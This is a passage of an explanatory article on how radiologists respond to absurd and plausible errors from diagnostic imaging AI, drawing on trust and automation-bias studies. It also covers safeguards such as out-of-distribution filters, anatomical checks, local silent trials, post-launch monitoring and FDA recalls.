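Radiology staff seem to have a similar double standard. At a hospital in Copenhagen, a new program for knee arthritis gave its first patient a classification that a local expert considered wrong. The team that had introduced the program then asked staff in the radiology department what error rates they would accept. On average, the staff would accept 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

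However, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This may be compatible with the admissions study, where participants who had not seen the model's predictions were also more confident in the model than in themselves. People may begin with high expectations of software and lower them once they see it fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an automated aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did, which suggests that a program needs many good alerts to make up for a bad one.

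### Why distrust can be reasonable

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared a decision aid that made mistakes only where people also made them with one that made mistakes only where most people were right, much like software that marks a pacemaker as a nodule. When an aid disagreed with them, people were more willing to take its advice if its mistakes resembled their own. They also considered that aid more useful.

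This preference need not be a bias. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about 100 images and gets 20 wrong. Two programs each get ten wrong, but on different images:

| | Errors like the radiologist's | Errors unlike the radiologist's |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors | 10, all where the radiologist is also wrong | 10, all where the radiologist is right |
| Images on which they disagree | 10 | 30 |
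| Program right when they disagree | 10 (100%) | 20 (67%) |
| Radiologist's errors that the program could correct | 10 | 20 |

The program with familiar errors is right every time it disagrees with the radiologist, so following it makes sense. The other program is wrong in a third of its disagreements with the radiologist. But it could correct twice as many of the radiologist's errors as the first program, because it makes errors on different images than the radiologist does (low error consistency).

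A radiologist who accepts everything from either program gets 90 images right. With the second program, a radiologist who recognises and rejects its ten mistakes gets all 100 right. Absurd errors are therefore the best kind for a program to make, if the radiologist rejects them and still considers its other alerts. A radiologist who is so annoyed by the errors that they ignore the program gets only 80 right again. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes the same trade-off, noting that a tool with humanlike abilities may add little to what a person already knows.

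### A test with baggage instead of patients

Searches of two research databases found no experiment that gave some radiologists absurd false alarms and others plausible ones. The closest experiment comes from airport security. Chavaillaz and colleagues asked 120 psychology students to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of cabin baggage. A program put a red frame around anything it identified as a weapon.

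For half of the students, the program raised false alarms on objects shaped like a weapon, such as a gun-shaped part of a suitcase's roller. For the other half, it raised them on objects such as a plastic box. The researchers also varied the program's accuracy, which was 91% for some students and 72% for others.

| | Plausible false alarms | Implausible false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that students accepted | 79% | 70% |
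| Ability to tell bags with and without weapons apart (d′) | 2.14 | 2.57 |

The measure d′ is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two kinds of bag apart. Students did better when the false alarms were implausible, which fits the idea that absurd errors are easier to reject.

The lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily show a loss of trust, because it includes both true and false alerts. Misses and false alarms were equally common in this experiment, so about 9% of the more accurate program's alerts were false, compared with about 28% of the less accurate program's. The average is 19%, so the nine-point drop could have occurred because students rejected about half of the false alerts they would otherwise have accepted, without dismissing more of the correct ones.

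The students' trust ratings were also about the same whether the program's mistakes were plausible or not, contrary to what Madhavan and colleagues had found. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected a machine to work differently from human vision and so not been surprised by odd mistakes. But the ratings didn't differ between the 91% and 72% programs either, even though the students had noticed the difference in accuracy, so the questionnaire may have been too insensitive to detect a loss of trust.

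The objects also differed less in plausibility than the examples suggest. In a pilot study, people rated how plausible it was that each framed object was a weapon, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.40 for the plausible objects and 0.25 for the implausible ones. A radiologist would probably find a pacemaker marked as a nodule even less plausible.

### Plausible errors that readers accept

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output over one's own judgement. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tested this by giving radiologists wrong AI results for chest X-rays. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of the abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental conditions. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, their false-positive rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The rate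 without AI was already very high, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday practice.

When the AI wrongly calls an image normal, it leaves no mark that might look absurd, so the reader has nothing in particular to reject. A false alert does have a location, and readers' responses depend on what they find there. A breast-screening study gives the clearest figures on this.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, collected mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. They saw marks from a commercial AI program in about half of the cases and from another radiologist in the rest. All the marks were plain boxes, and the researchers revealed their source only half of the time. The second readers could accept or dismiss each mark and add their own.

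Two radiologists later examined the program's marks. The table shows their counts and how often the second readers corrected the false marks. The percentages in the last column come from repeated readings, so several readers could have judged the same mark.

| What the program marked | Marks | False marks | False marks corrected by second readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large calcifications | 33 | 33 (100%) | 63% (29 of 46) |
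| Small calcifications | 121 | 105 (87%) | 46% (81 of 177) |
| Masses | 121 | 29 (24%) | 21% (9 of 42) |

Large calcifications are coarse lumps of calcium that radiologists usually recognise as harmless. Small ones are harder to judge because they can be an early sign of cancer, and a harmless mass can look much like a tumour. Readers therefore corrected the most recognisable mistakes three times as often as the least recognisable.

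The explanation may be how likely each type of finding was to be cancer, rather than how recognisable the mistake was. Three-quarters of the masses that the program marked were cancer, but none of the large calcifications were. It was therefore sensible for radiologists to be more cautious about dismissing a mass, even though that meant accepting more false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues did not ask readers how absurd each mark looked, so their study can't separate the two explanations.

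The second reader failed to correct 37% of the false alerts on large calcifications, even though these were easy to recognise. The program also marked 23 areas of breast tissue with no visible abnormality. These marks come closest to nonsensical errors, but the paper's text does not give a separate correction rate for them.

The study also found that, after accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI rather than a human. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that readers scrutinize AI more. It could also mean that the AI's errors were easier to spot, since much of the effect came from its false positives. Extra scrutiny would also apply to the AI's correct alerts, while obvious errors might not change how readers treat those alerts.

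Second readers dismissed 13 correct marks from the AI and none from human first readers. In one printed example, the AI had correctly marked a cancer in the right breast and wrongly marked a spot in the left, and the second reader dismissed the cancer. This is consistent with the wrong mark reducing trust in the correct one, but the cancers in the 13 cases were also mostly small or subtle, which could explain why readers dismissed them. In six of the cases the reader didn't know that the marks came from AI, so a general distrust of AI doesn't fully explain the dismissals.

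The AI did not improve screening overall. The final decision was right in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. Cancer was far more common in this sample than in ordinary screening, which may have made readers more alert than usual. The research team included someone from the program's maker, Hera-MI.

### Readers shown false aneurysms

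Kim, Schramm and colleagues tested plausible errors more directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Detection of Cerebral Aneurysms on Time-of-Flight MR-Angiography*. Nine radiologists each looked for aneurysms on the same 20 MR angiography scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had a false mark on a normal vessel that resembles an aneurysm: five on loops, three on small funnel-shaped widenings where a branch leaves an artery, and two on tiny branches.

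With the false marks on the screen, readers rated an aneurysm as more likely. Most of the increases were for places that the same reader had confidently called normal without AI. The effect on recommendations depended on experience, as shown by the number of follow-up examinations each group recommended for the ten falsely marked spots:

| Group of three readers | MRI, without AI | MRI, with AI | Catheter angiography, without AI | Catheter angiography, with AI |
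|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 9 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Qualified radiologists | 7 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each group made 30 judgements. The trainees recommended a follow-up for a harmless vessel in a third of theirs without AI and almost three-quarters with it. The small changes in the other groups could easily be due to chance.

The trainees also benefited from the program. Across all 20 scans, the share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. The neuroradiologists' specificity rose slightly, from 88% to 94%. Many readers said that a missed aneurysm was worse than a false alarm, so they might consider the trainees' extra false alarms acceptable.

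These false marks fooled trainees because they were not easy for trainees to recognize as wrong. Some of the same marks may have seemed nearly absurd to a neuroradiologist. The experiment didn't include an alert that was absurd to everyone, such as one in solid bone, so it cannot show how much more often trainees would have rejected such an alert.

Kim and colleagues may have increased the effect of the marks by first showing the readers five examples where the program was right and telling them to look at its marks before the original images. But half of the test scans had a false mark, which may have made readers more suspicious than they would be at work.

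Kottler told Knowable Magazine that AI can change a radiologist's level of suspicion without them realising it. This may be why surveys give a different impression. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 remote radiologists about a program that looks for bleeding in the brain. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The readers in the aneurysm experiment looked at the AI's marks before forming an impression, so they may not have experienced any conflict.

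### When accurate software seems inaccurate

Radiologists can also lose trust in software that raises too many false alarms, even if none of them are absurd. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening with stroke software at a US hospital. The software searched CT angiography scans for blockages in the brain's large arteries. The FDA has written to healthcare providers about this use (see the next section).

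Over 27 days in September 2021, 48 patients had the scan in the emergency department, and two of them had a blocked artery. The program found both, so its sensitivity was 100%. Its specificity was 92%, which means it raised a false alarm for about 8% of the other 46 patients:

46 × 0.08 ≈ 4 false alerts

The radiologists therefore saw two true alerts and about four false ones, a false discovery rate of 4 / 6 = 67%. That averages one false alert a week and one true alert every two weeks. They considered the program inaccurate, and the hospital stopped using it.

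The program's maker had reported that 95% to 98% of positive results were correct, compared with 33% at this hospital. Most of the difference comes from how common blocked arteries were in the two settings. The share of alerts that are true is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. In the maker's data it was between 45% and 62.2%. Keeping the sensitivity at 100% and the specificity at 92%, the formula gives:

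| Patients with a blocked artery | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 4.2%, as in the hospital | 35% |
| 45% | 91% |
| 62.2% | 95% |

The first result is 35% rather than 33% because the formula allows fractions of a patient.

Scaringi and colleagues plausibly blame the hospital's decision on a cognitive bias they call the accuracy paradox, but the radiologists may have had a good reason to dislike the program. If they would have found both blockages anyway, it mainly added four unnecessary interruptions. Its perfect sensitivity is also uncertain because it is based on only two patients.

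The number of false alarms and their appearance affect readers separately, though the two influences are easy to confuse. The baggage experiment changed how the false alarms looked while keeping their number the same. The explanation for the stroke case depends on the number of false alarms and would hold even if each one were on an artery that looked blocked, so making them look more sensible would not have changed the 67% rate. A radiologist who complains about "stupid" alerts might mean that there are too many or that they look absurd.

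The teleradiology survey also suggests that the number of false alerts matters. Only 12 of the 65 radiologists agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the time they spent on them outweighed the program's benefits.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

A program could give readers more information so that they know when to reject its advice. An experiment published in 2024 tested explanations with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with the patient's history and advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a local explanation, which was a box around the suspicious area. Others saw a global explanation, which consisted of similar images from earlier patients. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), gives the physicians' accuracy:

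| | With a box | With similar images |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians when the advice was right, but neither explanation enabled most of them to reject wrong advice. They also accepted or rejected advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the AI was right. Chien-Ming Huang, one of the senior researchers, warned that this kind of trust can lead to over-reliance.

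Boxes can still be the better choice if the AI is usually right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the figures imply an average accuracy of 0.9 × 92.8 + 0.1 × 23.6 = 85.9% with boxes and 79.4% with similar images. Assuming the figures are accurate, boxes give higher average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time.

The value of a box also depends on what is inside it. If the program draws a box around a pacemaker, the reader can see at once that it has made a mistake, but a box around a faint shadow in the lung draws attention to something that might be pneumonia and may convince the reader that it is. Showing the location should therefore help most with the errors that are already easiest to reject.

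Kottler would like programs to report a confidence score for each result instead of a simple yes or no. This would help if scores were lower for wrong results, but they aren't always. The hip-fracture detector described earlier marked some normal growth plates with a confidence above 0.73, and a network with too few possible answers can report pneumonia in a knee with 95% confidence. A high score might make readers trust the program even less when the error is absurd, but persuade them to accept the error when it is plausible.

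She also recommends checking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If a program is right 95 times out of 100 and a radiologist accepts 99 of its results, the radiologist must have accepted at least four wrong ones. A low rate of agreement can reveal that the radiologist is rejecting correct results. The agreement rate doesn't show which kinds of alert the radiologist is misjudging, so someone would still have to look at the images.

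### Do stated error rates help?

Telling people what a program gets wrong has had mixed results. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson suggested that specific information about an aid's limits would help people judge when to rely on it. Madhavan later found in *Is ignorance bliss?* (2014) that background information about a new system improved trust and use. But in the baggage experiment, explaining why the program might mistake harmless objects for weapons did not improve detection or trust, and it slowed students from 1.37 to 1.59 seconds on bags that contained a weapon. The explanation was short and included no practice with examples, so better training might have worked.

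*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested a system that recognises targets automatically. People who knew its false alarm rate trusted it more, but they trusted it at least as much when that rate was high as when it was low. Higher trust therefore doesn't prove that people have learned when to trust a system.

In the breast-screening study, all second readers received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew whether the first reader was human or AI, compared with 13.6% when they did not. This modest improvement suggests that information about failures is more useful when readers know which opinions it applies to, though most errors still went uncorrected.

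Scaringi and colleagues recommend telling radiologists the stroke software's false discovery rate for a hospital like theirs. A radiologist who expects two false alerts for every true one is less likely to conclude that the program has broken down. Knowing the rate would not help with an absurd alert, because the radiologist still wouldn't know why the program marked something that any radiologist could dismiss.

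*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Radiologists can usually overrule a detector, but may hesitate if they fear being sued.

Two readers in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. A mock-jury study published in 2025 suggests that this fear has some basis. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and was being sued. One case involved bleeding in the brain, and the other an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports these results for the brain case:

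| What participants read about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly if AI had found the bleeding. They were more lenient when told the AI's error rate. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks many people assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it when they learn it makes mistakes.

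The participants read short descriptions and did not hear a trial or deliberate as a jury. The abnormality was real in every version, so the study offers some evidence about the legal risk to radiologists of overruling a correct alert. It did not test how a jury would respond to evidence that the same program had also been marking pacemakers as tumours.

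## How can such errors be kept from harming patients?

A nonsensical error harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Developers can add checks that reject unsuitable images or remove implausible findings. Hospitals can test the software on their own scans, train its users and monitor its results. Each of these measures stops only some errors.

### Refusing the wrong kind of image

Software sometimes receives images it was not made for. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of eye clinics, where a photograph of the outside of the eye, or even a chest X-ray, can enter a workflow meant for photographs of the retina.

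The simplest check reads the label in the image file, which gives the body part, view and type of scan, and rejects any image the software does not cover. Staff sometimes enter the wrong label, so developers may also train a second program to recognise the image itself. *Analysis of Invasive Breast Cancer in Mammograms* (2025) describes such a filter, which passes only mammograms to a cancer detector.

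*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tested a filter on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images, including photographs and X-rays. The filter made one mistake, probably refusing a valid scan, for an accuracy of 99% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The sample is small, and even a filter that stopped all 50 of the other images might let through as many as 6% of such images in the long run. The test was also easy because it left out brain CT scans and damaged MRI scans, which a hospital is more likely to send by mistake than photographs.

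A filter of this kind should stop a pneumonia network from analyzing a knee X-ray. It would probably also have prevented the report of a collapsed lung on an X-ray of a child's abdomen. It would not prevent the Sheffield pacemaker error, because that image was a chest X-ray.

Staff also need to know when the software cannot process an image. Helse Bergen's procedure for a Norwegian mobile X-ray service, *Arbeidsflyt for bruk av Boneview KI beslutningsstøtte for skjelettundersøkelser ved mobil røntgentjeneste*, states that examinations are labelled "Out of scope" when the fracture program BoneView cannot process them.

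The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of what can happen without such a label. A program moves urgent head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but it is not approved for children and does not assess their scans. A radiographer notices bleeding in a child's brain and tells nobody, assuming the program will flag it. The radiologist finds the scan several hours later. The hospital then keeps the program for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the list.

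### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

An image can be of the right kind and still differ from the training images, perhaps because it comes from a new scanner or is badly underexposed. Developers can measure the difference using the feature values that a network calculates in its final layers. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) uses a common formula, based on the Mahalanobis distance, to recognise new types of scan:

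unfamiliarity = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of feature values for the new image, and μ is the average of these lists across the training images. The matrix Σ records how much each feature normally varies and which features tend to rise and fall together. If the software accepts several types of scan, it calculates the score for each type and keeps the lowest.

For two features that vary independently, the formula reduces to:

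unfamiliarity = ((f₁ − μ₁) / σ₁)² + ((f₂ − μ₂) / σ₂)²

Each σ is a standard deviation, the typical distance of a feature from its average. Suppose the first feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Three invented images would get these scores:

| Image | First feature | Second feature | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
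| Ordinary chest X-ray | 12 | 45 | 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 |
| Underexposed chest X-ray | 15 | 60 | 2.5² + 1² = 7.25 |
| Knee X-ray | 18 | 20 | 4² + 3² = 25 |

The developer then chooses a threshold and refuses any image that scores above it. If the features of valid scans follow a bell curve, the thresholds work out as follows:

| Valid scans accepted | Threshold | Valid scans refused, out of 10,000 | Underexposed X-ray | Knee X-ray |
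|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.99 | 500 | Refused | Refused |
| 99% | 9.21 | 100 | Accepted | Refused |
| 99.9% | 13.82 | 10 | Accepted | Refused |

Catching the underexposed X-ray therefore means refusing hundreds of valid scans. If the hospital also sends ten images of the wrong kind by mistake, and the strictest threshold stops all ten, 500 of the 510 refused images are valid scans. Staff who see this every day may start to override refusals without looking, much as the radiologists at the US hospital lost patience with their stroke software.

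*Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases* evaluates a score by how many unfamiliar images it catches while accepting 95% of valid ones. According to the paper, this result can differ sharply from the AUC. Suppose a score has an AUC of 0.90, and its values for valid and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that rejects 5% of valid scans would catch only about 57% of unfamiliar ones.

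The paper compares the distance with two measures based on the network's raw scores. One is 100% minus the highest softmax percentage. It would fail in the earlier example, where the pneumonia network was 95% confident about both a chest and a knee. The other is the negative logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. It is about −4 for the chest, with raw scores of 4 and 1, and about 6 for the knee, with raw scores of −6 and −9, so it separates the two. But an odd image with raw scores of 8 and 2 gets about −8, which rates it as more familiar than the ordinary chest X-ray. A metal object that produces large feature values could therefore pass the check.

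All these scores describe the whole image, while many nonsensical errors involve a small part of it. A pacemaker may barely change the score, and the end of a first rib appears in almost every chest X-ray used for training, so it is unlikely to register as unusual. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) bases its check on the area the software outlines as a tumour. This may work better for local oddities, but the check cannot run when the software outlines nothing, so it does not help with missed tumours. The researchers recommend it as one part of a screening process, not as a guarantee of safety.

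### Ruling out impossible places

Software can use an anatomical map to reject findings in the wrong place. A program outlines the organs, bones or vessels in the scan, and a rule then removes any suspected disease outside the areas where it can occur. For aneurysms, the rule could require each suspected aneurysm to touch an artery.

Maps are less useful for ordinary X-rays. The Sheffield pacemaker appeared over the lung, so the software would have had to outline the pacemaker as well as the lungs.

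A map can also hide real disease, such as the lung cancer behind a shoulder blade described earlier. On CT angiography, a map that mistakes part of an artery for bone could hide an aneurysm there, as removing bone from the images sometimes does.

Few researchers seem to have measured how many absurd findings a map removes on its own. Kuwabara and colleagues' aneurysm program partly applies the idea by searching only on vessels. A research program does the same, and its developers also tested whether combining two- and three-dimensional views reduces false alarms.

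### Combining flat and 3D views of an aneurysm

*Multidimensional Deep Learning Reduces False-Positives in the Automated Detection of Cerebral Aneurysms* (Terasaki, Yokota and colleagues, 2022) used 559 MR angiography examinations from three hospitals, containing 732 aneurysms. Its detection program first applies a brightness threshold to remove most tissue other than arteries. A filter then picks out blob-like points on the arteries, and the program cuts a small cube from the scan around each one. A network estimates the probability that each cube contains an aneurysm. The program marks a spot only if more than five cubes there have a probability above 50%.

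Terasaki and colleagues compared a network that received 15 flat pictures of each cube, made from different angles, with one that received the 3D cube itself and one that received both. Flat pictures can mislead because a bend in an artery may look like a bulge from one direction. A network that uses only 3D data has more numbers to adjust, so it is more likely to learn details peculiar to its training scans.

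In the internal test, the networks were tested on new patients from the same hospitals as the training patients. In each external test, they were trained on scans from two hospitals and tested on scans from the third. The table shows the number of false positives per scan when each network found 80% of the aneurysms.

| Test | Aneurysms | Flat pictures | 3D cubes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 143 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
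| External 1 | 156 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| External 2 | 162 | Did not reach 80% | Did not reach 80% | Did not reach 80% |

In the first external test, combining the views cut false positives by 29% compared with flat pictures and by 43% compared with 3D cubes. In the second, the combined network found at most 74.7% of the aneurysms, with 5.3 false positives per scan, while the network with flat pictures found 67.3%, with 5.0 false positives per scan. All the scans in the second test came from machines with weaker magnets, which Terasaki and colleagues suggest is one reason the results were poorer.

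Four or five false alarms per scan is still a lot for a radiologist to check. The newer version of Kuwabara and colleagues' program averaged fewer than one, though on different scans. Terasaki and colleagues also left out every scan without an aneurysm, so their figures do not measure how often the program would raise a false alarm on a healthy patient's scan.

Many of the remaining false alarms were at forks and bends in arteries, and the combined network often marked the places where branches leave the internal carotid. A trainee might make the same mistakes. The study shows that a better view of a vessel can reduce false alarms, but it did not count absurd ones separately.

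### Training on normal structures that look like disease

Developers can also collect examples of the structures that their software tends to mistake for disease and add them to the training set, labelled as normal. This should help because it makes the mistake contribute more to the average loss, which training reduces. Suppose only ten of 10,000 training X-rays show a pacemaker without a nodule, and the network gives each a nodule score of 0.9. Each has a loss of 2.30, but together they raise the average loss by only 10 × 2.30 / 10,000 = 0.002. If developers add 990 more, the same mistake raises the average loss by about 0.21.

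The new examples can create another shortcut. If none of the patients with pacemakers in the training set has cancer, the network may learn that a pacemaker means no cancer, which would be wrong for the Sheffield patient, who had both. The developer would therefore need pacemaker images with and without nodules, in about the same proportions as in other images.

Terasaki and colleagues used a related method. Before training their networks, they had a simpler program discard some of the cubes without aneurysms, based on features such as curvature and roundness. A larger share of the remaining aneurysm-free cubes should therefore resemble aneurysms. The networks still confused forks with aneurysms, so training on difficult examples evidently does not remove every mistake. It also does not help with structures the developer did not think to include.

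### Giving no firm answer

A program can also report uncertainty when its score is neither high nor low. BoneView draws a solid box around a definite finding and a dashed box around a doubtful one.

*Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* tested this kind of output on hip fractures in which the bone has cracked but not shifted. These fractures are easy to miss on an X-ray.

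| | AI, 197 with fractures | AI, 197 without | Radiologists, 197 with fractures | Radiologists, 197 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 189 | 1 | 160 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 6 | 8 | 22 | 6 |
| No fracture | 2 | 188 | 15 | 191 |

The AI gave a doubtful result for only 14 of the 394 patients, and six of those 14 had a fracture, so giving all 14 a CT scan would have been worthwhile. Half of the patients in the study had fractures, so in an ordinary emergency department a larger share of doubtful results would be false alarms.

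Letting the program abstain helps only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. To catch growth plates that it confidently marks as fractures, a developer would have to raise the confidence threshold, and more real fractures would then be marked as doubtful too.

Vision-language models are harder to control in this way because their reports usually lack scores and may not give a location that software could check against an anatomical map.

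### A silent trial on local scans

A hospital can run a new program in the background before doctors see its results. The Royal College of Radiologists calls this "shadow mode". The Sheffield study worked the same way.

The college's guidance includes an example protocol for software that detects collapsed lungs. In the simple version, staff collect every alert over a set period and check it against the image and the radiologist's report. The more thorough version also searches the reports for collapsed lungs that the program missed, and an expert reviews each disagreement. The hospital can then calculate how much the program might add:

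enhanced detection rate = extra cases found by the program / all confirmed cases

If doctors confirm 100 collapsed lungs and the program flagged six that the original reports had missed, the rate is 6%.

The protocol counts a case as correct when the program and the report both indicate a collapsed lung, so it can miss location errors like the one in Sheffield. To find nonsensical errors, the hospital would also have to check where the program placed each mark.

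Detecting rare errors requires a long trial. If a program makes an absurd mistake in one of every 500 scans, a trial of 500 scans has a 63% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,500 scans.

Test results from other hospitals are not always a good substitute for local testing. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) describes a test of the program RBfracture on 500 consecutive patients from each of three hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Overall sensitivity was similar, at 80% to 86%, but for wrists and hands it was 75% at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the others. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which performance fell by up to 24% on data from outside the developer's own collection. It also lists problems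 that may appear only once software is in use, including foreign objects in the image and rotated images.

More than 20 of the 70 hospitals in the Netherlands have fracture software, and each tests it locally first. A speaker quoted in the European Medical Journal's *Ethical AI in Radiology* asked whether this is sustainable, since hospitals do not retest every approved drug or CT scanner on their own patients. She answered, in part, that AI is unusually sensitive to changes in equipment, software and patients. Hospitals with similar scanners could share some of the work, but a shared test would not reveal a problem caused by one hospital's settings.

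### Teaching readers the known pitfalls

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that suppliers tell users where a program tends to fail. It also wants staff to practise overriding wrong results on images not being used in anyone's current care. The baggage experiment did not test this kind of practice, and the college's guidance does not include a trial of it.

Training should help most with mistakes that recur, such as one program's false marks on the falx in the Swedish study. A radiologist who knows about these marks can check the falx quickly and need not conclude that the whole program is useless. But a radiologist who has learned to dismiss marks on the falx might also dismiss a real haemorrhage there, so the training examples should include both false marks and real haemorrhages.

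### Monitoring after launch

A program that did well in a silent trial can get worse after a software update, a change of scanner or a change in the hospital's patients. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking how often the program and the radiologists disagree. In its example, a rise from 3% to 8% over two audits prompts staff to review the cases and watch the program more closely.

The rate at which radiologists disagree with the program is an insensitive measure of nonsensical errors. If these errors tripled from 0.2% to 0.6% of scans and nothing else changed, the disagreement rate would rise only from 3% to 3.4%. Radiologists who accept the program's mistakes because of automation bias would lower the rate even though the program had not improved. The college also recommends discussing individual AI errors at regular meetings and sharing them with other hospitals, which is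 more likely to reveal an absurd mark.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* describes a Norwegian example of monitoring. A team led by Kjetil Gundro Brurberg reviewed 1,052 emergency X-ray examinations from January 2024 at Bærum Hospital, near Oslo, where radiographers used BoneView and could override its results. The team published its findings in March 2026.

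The program produced 77 false positives and 24 false negatives, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It had labelled 57% of the false positives "doubtful", and leaving those out raised specificity to 96% without changing sensitivity. This supports using a doubtful category, although a doctor still has to decide what to do with those patients.

Most of the false positives were for fractures, 15 were for bone lesions, five were for dislocations and one was for an effusion, or fluid in a joint. The evaluation does not report how many of these a radiographer could have rejected at a glance. X-rays of the knee and lower leg made up 12% of examinations but half of the false negatives, so the hospital could teach its staff to be especially careful with those. Only one missed fracture, in a finger, may have delayed treatment.

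The radiographers overrode 33% of the program's wrong results (28 of 85) and 18% of its correct ones (176 of 965). They were better than chance at choosing which results to reject, but they accepted two-thirds of the wrong ones. Most overrides were of correct results because there were far more correct results than wrong ones. Some of these overrides may have been reasonable, for example if a patient without a fracture needed a doctor for another injury. Brurberg and colleagues concluded that radiographers using the program did better than the program alone.

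Even a large hospital may struggle to measure how AI affects patients. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* compared night shifts before and after orthopaedists started using BoneView without a radiologist on site. The hospital called back 31 of 13,813 patients before the change and 27 of 14,842 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What regulators can see

In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reminded healthcare providers that programs which search for blocked brain arteries are meant only to move urgent scans up the queue. Evidence from hospitals suggested that some providers did not know this. The FDA warned that a scan without an alert can still show a blockage, and that some programs do not check every artery, so a specialist must still read every scan.

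The American College of Radiology (2023) described an FDA-funded study of two such programs at two US medical centres. Both did about as well as their makers had reported on the largest arteries, but they did worse on smaller branches and could not interpret "quite a few" scans. The college was also concerned that the programs send alerts straight to doctors' phones, because a doctor may mistake an alert for a diagnosis before a radiologist has checked it. An absurd alert would then reach someone less able than a radiologist to recognise the error.

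Recalls give a broader view of what goes wrong. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices authorised by the FDA were linked to 182 recalls. They counted each pairing of a recall with a device, so one fault that affected several products counted more than once. Manufacturers attributed the recalls to these causes, among others:

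| Cause | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazards | 14 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 |

The recalls cover all kinds of faults and many devices that do not read images. Even the 109 diagnostic or measurement errors are not a count of nonsensical errors. A program that occasionally marks a pacemaker is unlikely to be recalled, since the manufacturer can treat those marks as part of the program's expected false-positive rate.

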